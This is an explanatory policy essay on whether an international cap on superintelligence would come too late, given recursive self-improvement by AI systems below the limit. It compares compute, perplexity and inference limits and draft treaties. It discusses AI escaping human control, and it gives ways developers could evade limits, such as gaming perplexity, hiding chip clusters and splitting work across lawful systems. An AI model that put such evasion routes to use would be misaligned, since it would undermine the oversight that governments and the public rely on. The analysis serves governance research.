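# Would a cap on superintelligence come too late? Self-improving AI below the limit

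## What a superintelligence cap is, and why it might come too late

A superintelligence cap is a proposed limit, usually an international one, on how far anyone may develop artificial intelligence. It would forbid superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, but allow weaker systems for medicine, software, science and trade. The main objection is that a cap might come too late. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. If systems that the cap permits can take over enough of that work, they might produce a forbidden successor before governments notice how close AI is to the limit.

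Definitions of superintelligence differ. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines it as a system that would reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. A cap at that level would permit an AI that matched human experts across a broad range of fields, including AI research. A cap based on a looser definition would permit less, but it could still allow a system that excelled at AI research while remaining mediocre at many other kinds of cognitive work.

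### Training compute and effective compute

Developers first train a model by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers using a large amount of data. Running the finished model is called inference. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. People who draft limits favour training compute because big training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. Training compute has also been a good rough guide to how capable a model will be. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

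A limit on training compute does not count the compute used for inference. A company could train a single permitted model and then run thousands of copies of it as researchers without adding to its training total. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for agentic inference, the running of models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

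The other is skill in using the compute. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* combines the two in the usual way, by defining effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a chosen date.

Suppose a treaty limits every training run to 10^24 FLOP. When it takes effect, a run at the limit has an effective compute of 10^24 FLOP. Researchers then find methods that are ten times more efficient. A run at the limit still uses the same chips and the same electricity, and an inspector who counts operations would see no change, but it now produces a model that would have required 10^25 FLOP under the old methods.

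Genewein and colleagues break recent yearly growth in effective compute into three factors: about 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. A compute cap stops hardware and investment from enlarging any single run, but it doesn't limit improvements in algorithms.

That remaining factor is poorly known. The Epoch AI essay puts it at around 10 a year, well above the DeepMind figure, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. The range is wide because the estimates rest on few models, many with undisclosed training compute, and on shaky statistical assumptions. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a higher estimate of 16 to 60.

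The MIRI figure, however, measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a given level of capability falls once some model has reached that level. Part of that reduction can come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a bigger one. As the Epoch AI essay points out, distillation reduces the compute needed for a known capability but doesn't make a higher one possible with the same compute. Catch-up progress is therefore less of a threat to a cap meant to prevent a capability that no system yet has than the largest figures suggest. It is more of a threat to a cap set below existing models, because developers can train smaller models on their outputs.

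### Good's argument, and where it starts

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

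In that form, the argument doesn't count against a superintelligence cap, because the explosion starts from a machine that the cap already forbids. The objection works only if the explosion can start earlier, as Good had described in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). There he required only a machine "good enough" to be put to work on designing a better one. Most of the debate now is about how capable that machine must be, and whether that level lies below the cap.

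The process they are arguing about is called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then help to build theirs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, complains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that policy debate treats RSI as something that either happens or does not, when it is a broad spectrum. Eli Lifland quotes the passage in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Three parts of the spectrum need separate names.

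The mildest form is assistance, in which people decide what to try and AI helps them do it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff at first copied short snippets of code from chatbots, and later had coding agents that wrote and edited whole files. A stronger form is the automation of most research, in which AI systems do most of the work of designing, running and interpreting experiments, while people set the direction and handle what the systems do badly. The strongest form is full RSI, in which each model builds its successor with no human involved. Amodei writes that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon.

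The objection to a cap does not depend on full RSI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, made a related point when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. It said the company's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably before automating it fully. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly, and people must still do the other tenth at their old speed. Research then goes ten times faster, and it can't go any faster until someone automates the last tenth. A tenfold speed-up might be enough to defeat a treaty.

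### The objection, step by step

Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI systems below the cap can do most AI research.
2. That research raises capability without breaking the cap.
3. The gain is large enough to cross the line that the cap was meant to hold.
4. The gain comes faster than the parties to the agreement can detect it and respond.
5. Therefore a cap aimed at the endpoint fails.

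Premise 1 is an empirical claim about what AI can do, and opinion on it has changed quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months. This is one informed observer's forecast, and he presents it as surprising.

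Premise 2 is also empirical, but it depends on how the drafters define the cap. If they define it in FLOP, the premise is that better methods can raise effective compute while the number of operations stays the same, as in the treaty example. If they define it by capability, nearly everything below the limit is lawful by definition. The first clear violation is then the superintelligent system itself, so an enforcer who waits for a violation will act too late.

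Premise 3 depends on the margin, which is the factor by which effective compute must still grow to get from the cap to the capability it is meant to block. Nobody has measured this margin. The table assumes, for illustration, that it is 1,000, and gives the time needed to cover it by algorithmic progress alone, first at the ordinary pace and then with research running ten times faster. The tenfold figure comes from *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, which gives it as an example of what might happen once AI can fully automate AI research.

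| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time at the ordinary pace | Time at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | about 10 years | about 1 year |
| 10× | 3 years | under 4 months |
| 50× | about 21 months | about 2 months |

The left-hand column covers Epoch AI's range, and the resulting times run from a decade down to two months. A larger margin would lengthen all of them. The table also assumes that good methods keep arriving while nobody is allowed to train anything bigger, an assumption that critics of the objection doubt. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists several possible obstacles, including diminishing returns to the search for new ideas, the need to retrain each new model from scratch, and the compute that experiments require. It concludes that none of them is decisive.

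Genewein and colleagues describe the same uncertainty in terms of growth curves. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research improves AI, the growth rate can itself rise as capability rises. This is called hyperbolic growth, and in theory such a curve reaches infinity in finite time. Real processes run into frictions long before that, and the curve flattens into an S-shape. Nobody knows when frictions would slow AI research, and a formal growth model can narrow the question only as far as its inputs allow. The curve would also have to flatten below superintelligence to help a government that wanted to stop short of that level.

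Premise 4 compares two lengths of time. The first is the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence. The second is how long governments take to notice a change, agree on what they have seen, decide what to do and make companies comply. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

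The image is apt but settles less than it seems to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses a "capability-control gap" between what AI can do and what people can monitor and interrupt. It notes that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may have room to spare. Four months might be enough for inspectors who already work inside the laboratories and have an agreed power to halt a project, but it would be far too short for states that have to negotiate a response from scratch. Premise 4 is therefore the premise that treaty drafters can do most to make false through what they write into the treaty.

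The conclusion needs all four premises. If permitted systems cannot do most of the research, the extra labour never appears. If raising capability requires larger training runs, the effort openly breaks a compute cap and inspectors can catch it. If the gain is smaller than the margin, it stops short of superintelligence. And if progress is slow enough, the parties can see it happening and lower the limit. Evidence for one premise does not carry over to the others, a point Sienicki and Sienicki make about arguments for catastrophe in general. If each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 24 per cent chance. That would still be a serious defect in a treaty whose single purpose is to prevent superintelligence, and other routes to failure, such as secret violation, would add to the risk.

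### Three kinds of rule, and the sceptics

The proposals differ in what they restrict. An endpoint cap targets superintelligence itself, with the limit defined by either compute or capability. The plainest example would be a treaty that banned any system better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks and allowed everything short of that. An early cap stops development before AI can automate AI research, so that premise 1 never comes true. MIRI researchers have drafted an international agreement of this type, with a low ceiling on training runs. A process rule restricts how companies use AI to build more AI, without limiting capability, mainly to gain time against premise 4. One example is Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a markedly stronger model may work on its successors.

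A defender of the endpoint cap can answer the objection by rejecting any one of its premises. One school of sceptics would reject three of them, holding that even very capable research systems would not carry AI past the line unnoticed. On premise 2, the Epoch AI essay suggests that much of the measured progress in software may have come from a few methods that pay off only in large training runs, in which case a freeze on compute would slow software progress too. Its author leans towards thinking this bottleneck is strong but does not rule out an explosion. Against premise 3, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that recent gains come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. Progress on such tasks need not bring the other abilities that a self-improving system would require.

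The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes furthest in separating the steps. He writes that handing tasks to AI, automating a whole process, faster progress, RSI and an explosion are all different things. He expects that even if AI could do every task anyone can specify, people would still do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. On this view, progress would be gradual and depend on people, so premises 3 and 4 both fail. Narayanan values this human bottleneck because it keeps people in control, and he thinks a closed loop of AI building AI is a more important and more tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence.

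## The case for forbidding superintelligence itself

People who favour an endpoint cap want the law to ban superintelligence and leave the rest of AI alone. The best-known call for such a cap is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, signed the statement. So did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

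The ban would end only if scientists agreed that they could control a superintelligence and the public also accepted having one. Neither condition restricts the AI that companies build in the meantime. The demand is one sentence long, and its organisers left it to legislators and diplomats to define, measure and enforce the limit.

### From a demand to a legal text

Two years earlier, Andrea Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, had drafted a treaty with two separate prohibitions in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). Under the first, states would ban the development, possession and use, civilian or military, of any system above a compute limit called the "Moratorium Threshold", which starts at 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 FLOP and that limit, developers could continue if they followed safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits.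 The second prohibition is based on capability and applies however little compute a developer uses. It covers both superintelligence and "human-level" AI, which Miotti defines as human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks.

That makes the treaty much stricter than an endpoint cap. A system that matched people across most intellectual work would be illegal long before it surpassed them. The compute ceiling was low even for its time. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released earlier in 2023, took about twenty times as much. Miotti would let a new international agency lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. This resembles the first condition in the Statement, but the treaty has no counterpart to the second.

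In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, an opinion article for TIME, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

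The bill's pause matters more than its permanent ban for the objection that a cap would come too late. The pause would stop companies from developing systems that might automate AI research, so the bill would work as an early cap while the pause lasted. Once the regulations were in place, the pause would end and the ban would remain. The regulations would then determine whether permitted systems could do most of the work of building their successors. The bill would also bind only the United States, so it could not by itself reassure or restrain a rival state.

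### Reasons for drawing the line there

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes this argument most carefully in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human (2025). He separates the AI developments that states must prohibit from those they must manage. He puts runaway progress to superintelligence in the first group, and wants everything in that group defined as crisply as possible, with practical verification and enforcement. He puts powerful general-purpose systems in the second group because people already use them and they raise endless borderline cases. He would manage these systems through licensing, safety standards and legal liability.

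A ban on superintelligence has political appeal because people who disagree about other uses of AI can support it. Casar summarizes his bill as "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and someone can agree with that whatever they think about chatbots in schools or AI in the workplace. The mixed list of names under the Statement is some evidence of this appeal. Signing is easy, though, and a treaty that made states give up profitable systems would be a harder test of the agreement.

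Supporters also want to keep the benefits of weaker AI, and how much they keep depends on where the cap is set. Miotti's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have outlawed systems that the public was already using. Aguirre proposes 10^27 FLOP, which was more than any developer had used on a system when he wrote, so his cap would not have outlawed any existing system. But each tenfold increase in the cap also reduces the safety margin. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's central estimate, it would be three years before a lawful run at Miotti's ceiling could match what a run at Aguirre's ceiling can do today, so Aguirre's cap gives up three years of margin to keep more of the benefits.

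The remaining reason is that an endpoint cap requires less of states. Aguirre thinks the United States and China could each decide, for their own reasons, not to build something that neither could control. He compares this with armies of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, which are probably feasible and which militaries have chosen not to create. A treaty would then only have to assure each side that the other was keeping to a decision it had already made. Enforcement would fall on few firms, since one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips.

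This last point is weaker than it looks. The same few firms would enforce an early cap, so a higher limit would let states give up less but would hardly reduce the inspection needed. It can even make inspection harder. Suppose two rivals are both legally just below the limit, each with AI that could do most of the research needed to cross it. Either could cross within months, so each would want much closer access to the other's laboratories, and would have to trust its inspectors more, than if both had stopped years short of the limit.

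### Limits that rise in stages

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a version with several limits instead of one. The proposal began with an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on a measure called perplexity.

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To measure perplexity, researchers give the model text that it did not train on and record the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. They then average the logarithms. For a text of N tokens, the loss in bits is

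L = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens)

and the perplexity is 2^L. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/16 has a loss of 4 bits and a perplexity of 16. If it improves to 1/8, the loss falls to 3 bits and the perplexity to 8. Lower is better. The bits are also the space that a computer would need to store each token with the model's help, so a better predictor is a better compressor.

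Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the varied techniques in modern AI use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. He therefore expects surprising new abilities to come mainly from better compression. Mint's *Explained* quotes his conclusion that perplexity could serve as a shared benchmark "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process".

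That phrase addresses the main weakness of a cap measured in FLOP. A more efficient training method, whether found by a person or an AI, lowers perplexity but doesn't show up in a count of operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

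Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to commit not to cross each one until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. He warns that AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027 and outpace the work on monitoring. But Rosario (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that he gave neither a value nor a date for the first limit. Without both, we can't know whether it would constrain developers before or after AI could do most AI research.

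Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, made a broader proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that society should limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the models, which has become harder as the models have grown more capable. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman adds that the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety grow.

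Altman and Brockman propose a different endpoint from the Statement's. They would permit superintelligence in principle but restrict how far it may exceed us. Their reason is that even a perfectly aligned system, one that did what people intended, might escape human control if it went far enough beyond human understanding. They also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Taken alone, though, the relative limit is the form of endpoint cap most exposed to the objection, because every stage of recursive self-improvement could take place below it. The protection would have to come from the thresholds on the way to the limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the essay leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, and that outsiders cannot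 verify OpenAI's perplexity figures.

### What a perplexity limit would miss

Developers build a frontier model in two main stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, and later training, much of it reinforcement learning, rewards it for doing tasks well. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering, has greatly increased capabilities without reducing perplexity.

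OpenAI's figures suggest how large the gap can be. Mowshowitz reads the company's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2. If that is right, a limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have let through nearly everything OpenAI achieved until late 2025. The figures can't support much more than that, because OpenAI measured them on a small set of text and changed how it splits text into tokens along the way. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

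In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company by publishing its pretraining curve. He welcomes loss as a research tool, but one of the disadvantages he lists of using it as a limit is that it neglects reinforcement learning. Models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things, through reinforcement learning. Those skills are central to automating AI research, so a company could keep improving its artificial researchers while its models' loss stayed the same.

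Developers could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), three researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would do badly at predicting ordinary text. Suppose one token in a hundred contains a Z, and the model gives each of those a probability of one in a billion, for a loss of about 30 bits each. If it averages 3 bits on the other tokens, its overall average would be nearly 3.3, and its perplexity would rise from 8 to almost 10 with hardly any loss of ability. An auditor could catch a trick this crude, but subtler ones exist. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing progress, and they would accept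 it as one part of a larger set of rules.

The thresholds would also be hard to set. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence near that floor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values on OpenAI's graph. So nobody can yet pick the perplexity that lies just short of an automated AI researcher. Setting that limit would require the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal, and direct tests of research ability look like the obvious candidates.

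### Can the ban reach the steps towards superintelligence?

Defenders of an endpoint cap argue that it could apply before the forbidden system exists, because it would ban *developing* superintelligence, and development starts well before success. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Miotti took some of his treaty's principles, offers a precedent. It counts precursors, the ingredients used to make toxic chemicals, as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and amounts fit that purpose.

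A similar rule for AI would let an inspector halt a project to build superintelligence years before it succeeded. It would catch a company that announced the aim, as several now do. But the ingredients of superintelligence also have many permitted uses. A coding agent that improves a training method for a lawful medical model is doing the same work as one that improves it for a forbidden successor, and the improved method can be used for either. A rule that depends on purpose remains a pure endpoint cap, and companies can comply by describing their purpose more modestly. Closing that loophole would mean forbidding the work whatever its purpose, which would turn the cap into a process rule.

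Miotti's treaty deals with better methods by lowering the compute threshold. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, on the expectation that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. If methods became ten times more efficient each year, a tenfold cut at each annual meeting would restore the original limit. But if AI made research ten times faster, the same gain would take a little over five weeks, and an annual meeting would come far too late. The agency Miotti wants could adjust the thresholds itself, which might be quick enough, but his treaty only commits states to negotiate the agency's creation. The treaty also requires states to prepare and regularly test emergency plans for halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Those plans would save time once somebody had noticed the danger, but they would help least against progress that stayed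 below the thresholds.

Aguirre responds by proposing limits on running AI as well as training it. He would set a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute that goes into any model's output, and another of 10^20 FLOP per second on the rate at which a system may run. The rate limit covers all the networks and software that a system connects. This closes part of the gap left by a training cap, because it limits how many copies of a legal model one system can run for AI research.

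The rate Aguirre chose for his cap is very high, however. By his estimate, about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can run at 10^18 FLOP per second, so his cap allows a system roughly 100,000 of them. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs two operations per parameter (one of its adjustable internal numbers) to produce a token. For a model that uses a trillion parameters at a time, the cap would permit 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies each writing 50 tokens a second. Real systems run well below this ideal rate, but even a tenth as many copies would be a far larger research staff than any AI company has. To hold one system to a thousand copies, regulators would have to cut the rate to 10^17 FLOP per second, which is below the level at which Aguirre would require a company even to report the system.

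A company could also divide the work among several systems, each within the limit, and have people carry results between them. Aguirre describes chips that would make a single oversized system hard to build, because they connect only to an approved list of other chips or stop working when their licence for a set amount of computing runs out. Neither kind would restrict the number of separate lawful systems unless the licensing authority also kept a total for each company. With such a total and a much lower rate, an inference cap could slow automated research considerably. Regulators who set it for that purpose would be imposing a process rule, though one still measured in FLOP. At Aguirre's starting figures, the inference cap is a backstop to an endpoint cap, and he accepts that better algorithms may force the limits down or make compute largely irrelevant.

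Aguirre suggests in a footnote that it would also be wise to forbid systems that can autonomously self-improve. This would outlaw full recursive self-improvement but not the automation of most research, and that automation may be enough for the objection to hold.

ControlAI went further in *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Miotti and others to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. The conditions for its first phase include a ban on AIs that improve AIs and a limit on how generally intelligent any system may be. The ban answers the objection directly because it stops the research loop before it produces superintelligence. It is also a process rule, and a stricter one than the waiting period Amodei has proposed. Aguirre endorses the plan but expects it to take even more political will and coordination than his own, since it would channel all frontier development through a single international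 body. Campaigners who began by asking states for one narrow prohibition would then be asking them to give up national control of the most advanced AI research.

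## The case for stopping before AI can automate AI research

An early cap is meant to keep any permitted system from being able to do most AI research, which would make premise 1 of the objection false. MIRI's Technical Governance Team released the most developed plan of this kind in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) sets out a full treaty with a commentary on its articles.

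The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues aim to halt progress well before that point, while AI still cannot automate AI research. A system that could do so might not be catastrophic in itself, but they fear it would start a feedback loop and produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. States that waited for the loop to start would have to stop it while it was accelerating. Scher and colleagues also think developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, before superintelligence arrives.

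The draft treaty also avoids a weakness in bans that depend on a developer's purpose. If a company breaks the training limits without permission, the treaty presumes it is trying to build superintelligence, whatever the company says the model is for.

### Limits on training and chips

The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body under them would run the inspections. The treaty would sort training runs by size.

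| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs advance approval, and inspectors may monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Illegal, apart from special exemptions |

The rule in the last row stops companies from evading the cap by further training their existing models. In the middle band, a developer must give the technical body access to its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and they check that it uses only methods on an approved list. If the model shows worrying abilities during training, the technical body can order a pause.

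To prevent secret training, states would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared and monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the training limits. On optimistic assumptions, 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Somebody with a small cluster could therefore train small models unobserved, but would need years to train a forbidden one.

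Larger hidden clusters are a bigger danger. Scher and colleagues expect investigators to find a cluster of 100,000 chips easily and one of 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. A hidden cluster of 500 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks. The treaty therefore also relies on sales records, whistleblowers and up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country.

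The technical body could adjust the limits much faster than the annual meeting in Miotti's treaty could. Its director could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Either country could therefore restore the old limit by refusing.

### Why the ceiling is so low

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the agreement's proposed limits on training compute. MIRI would prefer to limit what AI can do, but people only learn what a model can do after training it, which may be too late. Anyone can estimate a training run's compute before it starts.

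A training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. It would use about a quarter as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and a fifth as much as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both were close to the frontier in 2025. But MIRI concedes that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train an automated AI researcher or a superintelligence. Companies can use small experiments to forecast how well a larger model will predict text if methods and data stay the same, but they can't easily infer its research ability from that forecast.

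The team therefore calls its ceiling a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to produce superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts. It is also betting that later illegal research will not make superintelligence possible with 10^22 FLOP, the level below which nobody monitors runs.

Uncertainty is a good reason for a low ceiling, but it doesn't favour 10^24 FLOP over 10^23. The choice also reflects a wish to keep useful AI available and leave some room for better methods. MIRI imagines the agreement starting one or two years after it wrote the proposal. If methods improve threefold a year, a training run at the ceiling after two years would match a 2025 run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice the compute of DeepSeek-R1. The newest models would also have advanced by then, so the ceiling would still look low beside them. But it would permit more capable models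 with each year of delay, so states that adopted the agreement late would need to lower it to get the intended protection.

### Restrictions on research

A training limit alone does not address premise 2, so Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. They see three ways better methods could defeat their limits.

Steady progress is the most predictable of these. The team estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, well below Epoch AI's central figure of about tenfold. Even at the slower rate, after three years a cluster of 16 chips could do in 27 days what would have taken it two years at the start. Ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. The team doubts that anyone could monitor them and thinks it would be wrong to try.

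Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Regulators can lower thresholds on a schedule to keep up with a steady decline, but another advance like the transformer could arrive with little warning.

Finally, somebody could find a new paradigm for building AI that doesn't use deep learning. Scher and colleagues think other paradigms would probably need far less compute, and they admit that the agreement they propose would fail if one succeeded.

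Article VIII of the treaty therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers methods for training AI across scattered, unmonitored chips, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities. The technical body would decide which restricted work to ban and which to allow under supervision.

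Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers near the restricted areas and penalises violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, check where they now work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The list of approved training methods provides another check, because an unfamiliar method in a monitored run suggests that somebody has been doing forbidden research.

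Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. As a precedent, they cite a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

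The checks would work best against steady progress that requires large teams and many experiments. They would work much less well against a new paradigm, which might need only a few people with ordinary computers, as the team acknowledges. The chip limits also offer the least protection against a new paradigm.

### When running a model becomes the problem

These controls mostly concern how people make new models. Scher and colleagues think such controls are enough only while existing models are safe to run. Once someone has trained a system that can automate a substantial part of AI development, they argue, states must control inference as well as training. Otherwise the system could discover more efficient methods that make up for the limits on hardware.

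Controls on inference would be much more invasive than controls on training. Inspectors can often distinguish training from inference without seeing the content. With 2025 methods, chips must exchange far more data during training than when they run a finished model. Slow cables between the chips would therefore let a company run a model but stop it from training one.

No such physical difference separates harmless inference from AI research. A model that improves a hospital's booking software may use the same chips and electricity as one that improves a training algorithm. An inspector would have to read the text going in and out of the model, or trust software to screen it. That could expose private conversations and trade secrets, and no army would want a rival's inspectors to see what it asks its AI. Companies already screen for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues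 don't know whether that screening catches everything. They warn that checking inference might become impossible as AI grows more capable.

Automated research would also undermine Article IX, because the article's checks depend on skilled people being scarce. Officials can interview a few thousand researchers and follow their careers. A secret project that used AI instead would employ fewer people, leaving fewer careers to follow and fewer potential whistleblowers. MIRI notes that research bans would be harder to verify if AI capable of research became widely available.

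The best argument for an early cap is that states can lower a training limit at any time, but doing so does not remove a model that somebody has already trained. Once an automated researcher exists, states can no longer rely mainly on the less invasive controls.

### The models that already exist

That argument also creates a problem for the agreement, which would let people keep using models from before it took effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights, or trained parameters, of many of these models, so no treaty could recall every copy.

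The cap on further training limits how far people could improve these models, but it would still allow some improvement. Someone could use up to 10^22 FLOP to train an old model to do better AI research without approval for the run, although the research restrictions might forbid the project. New ways of prompting a model can also improve its performance without any training, and the team wants the technical body to watch for them.

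Scher and colleagues focus on training because, they write, existing AIs as of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the development of superintelligence by being run. But that November, their colleagues at MIRI cited anecdotal evidence that AI was starting to speed up development significantly inside AI companies, and thought it plausible that AI could carry out frontier research by itself in a couple of years. If present models can already automate a substantial part of AI development, the reasoning behind the agreement implies that states should control inference from the day it takes effect.

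A speed-up measured inside today's companies would not settle whether AI can automate enough research to threaten the agreement. Those companies would have stopped frontier research under the agreement, so the danger would come from secret or disguised projects, and it would depend on how few people such a project needed. If AI made each of twenty engineers 50% more productive, they would do the work of thirty, which would hardly threaten the agreement. If it let twenty do the work of two thousand, the checks in Article IX would fail. Inference controls therefore become necessary somewhere between AI assisting researchers and AI automating most research. Scher and colleagues do not say how much automation counts as substantial, so a government could not use their text to decide whether AI had reached that point.

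The chip limit offers some protection here. Sixteen H100s could run at most about 160 copies of a large model, and in practice far fewer. The figure of 160 comes from the same rule of thumb that gave a million copies under Aguirre's rate limit. Anyone who wanted a large automated research staff would have to use a monitored site or hide many more chips.

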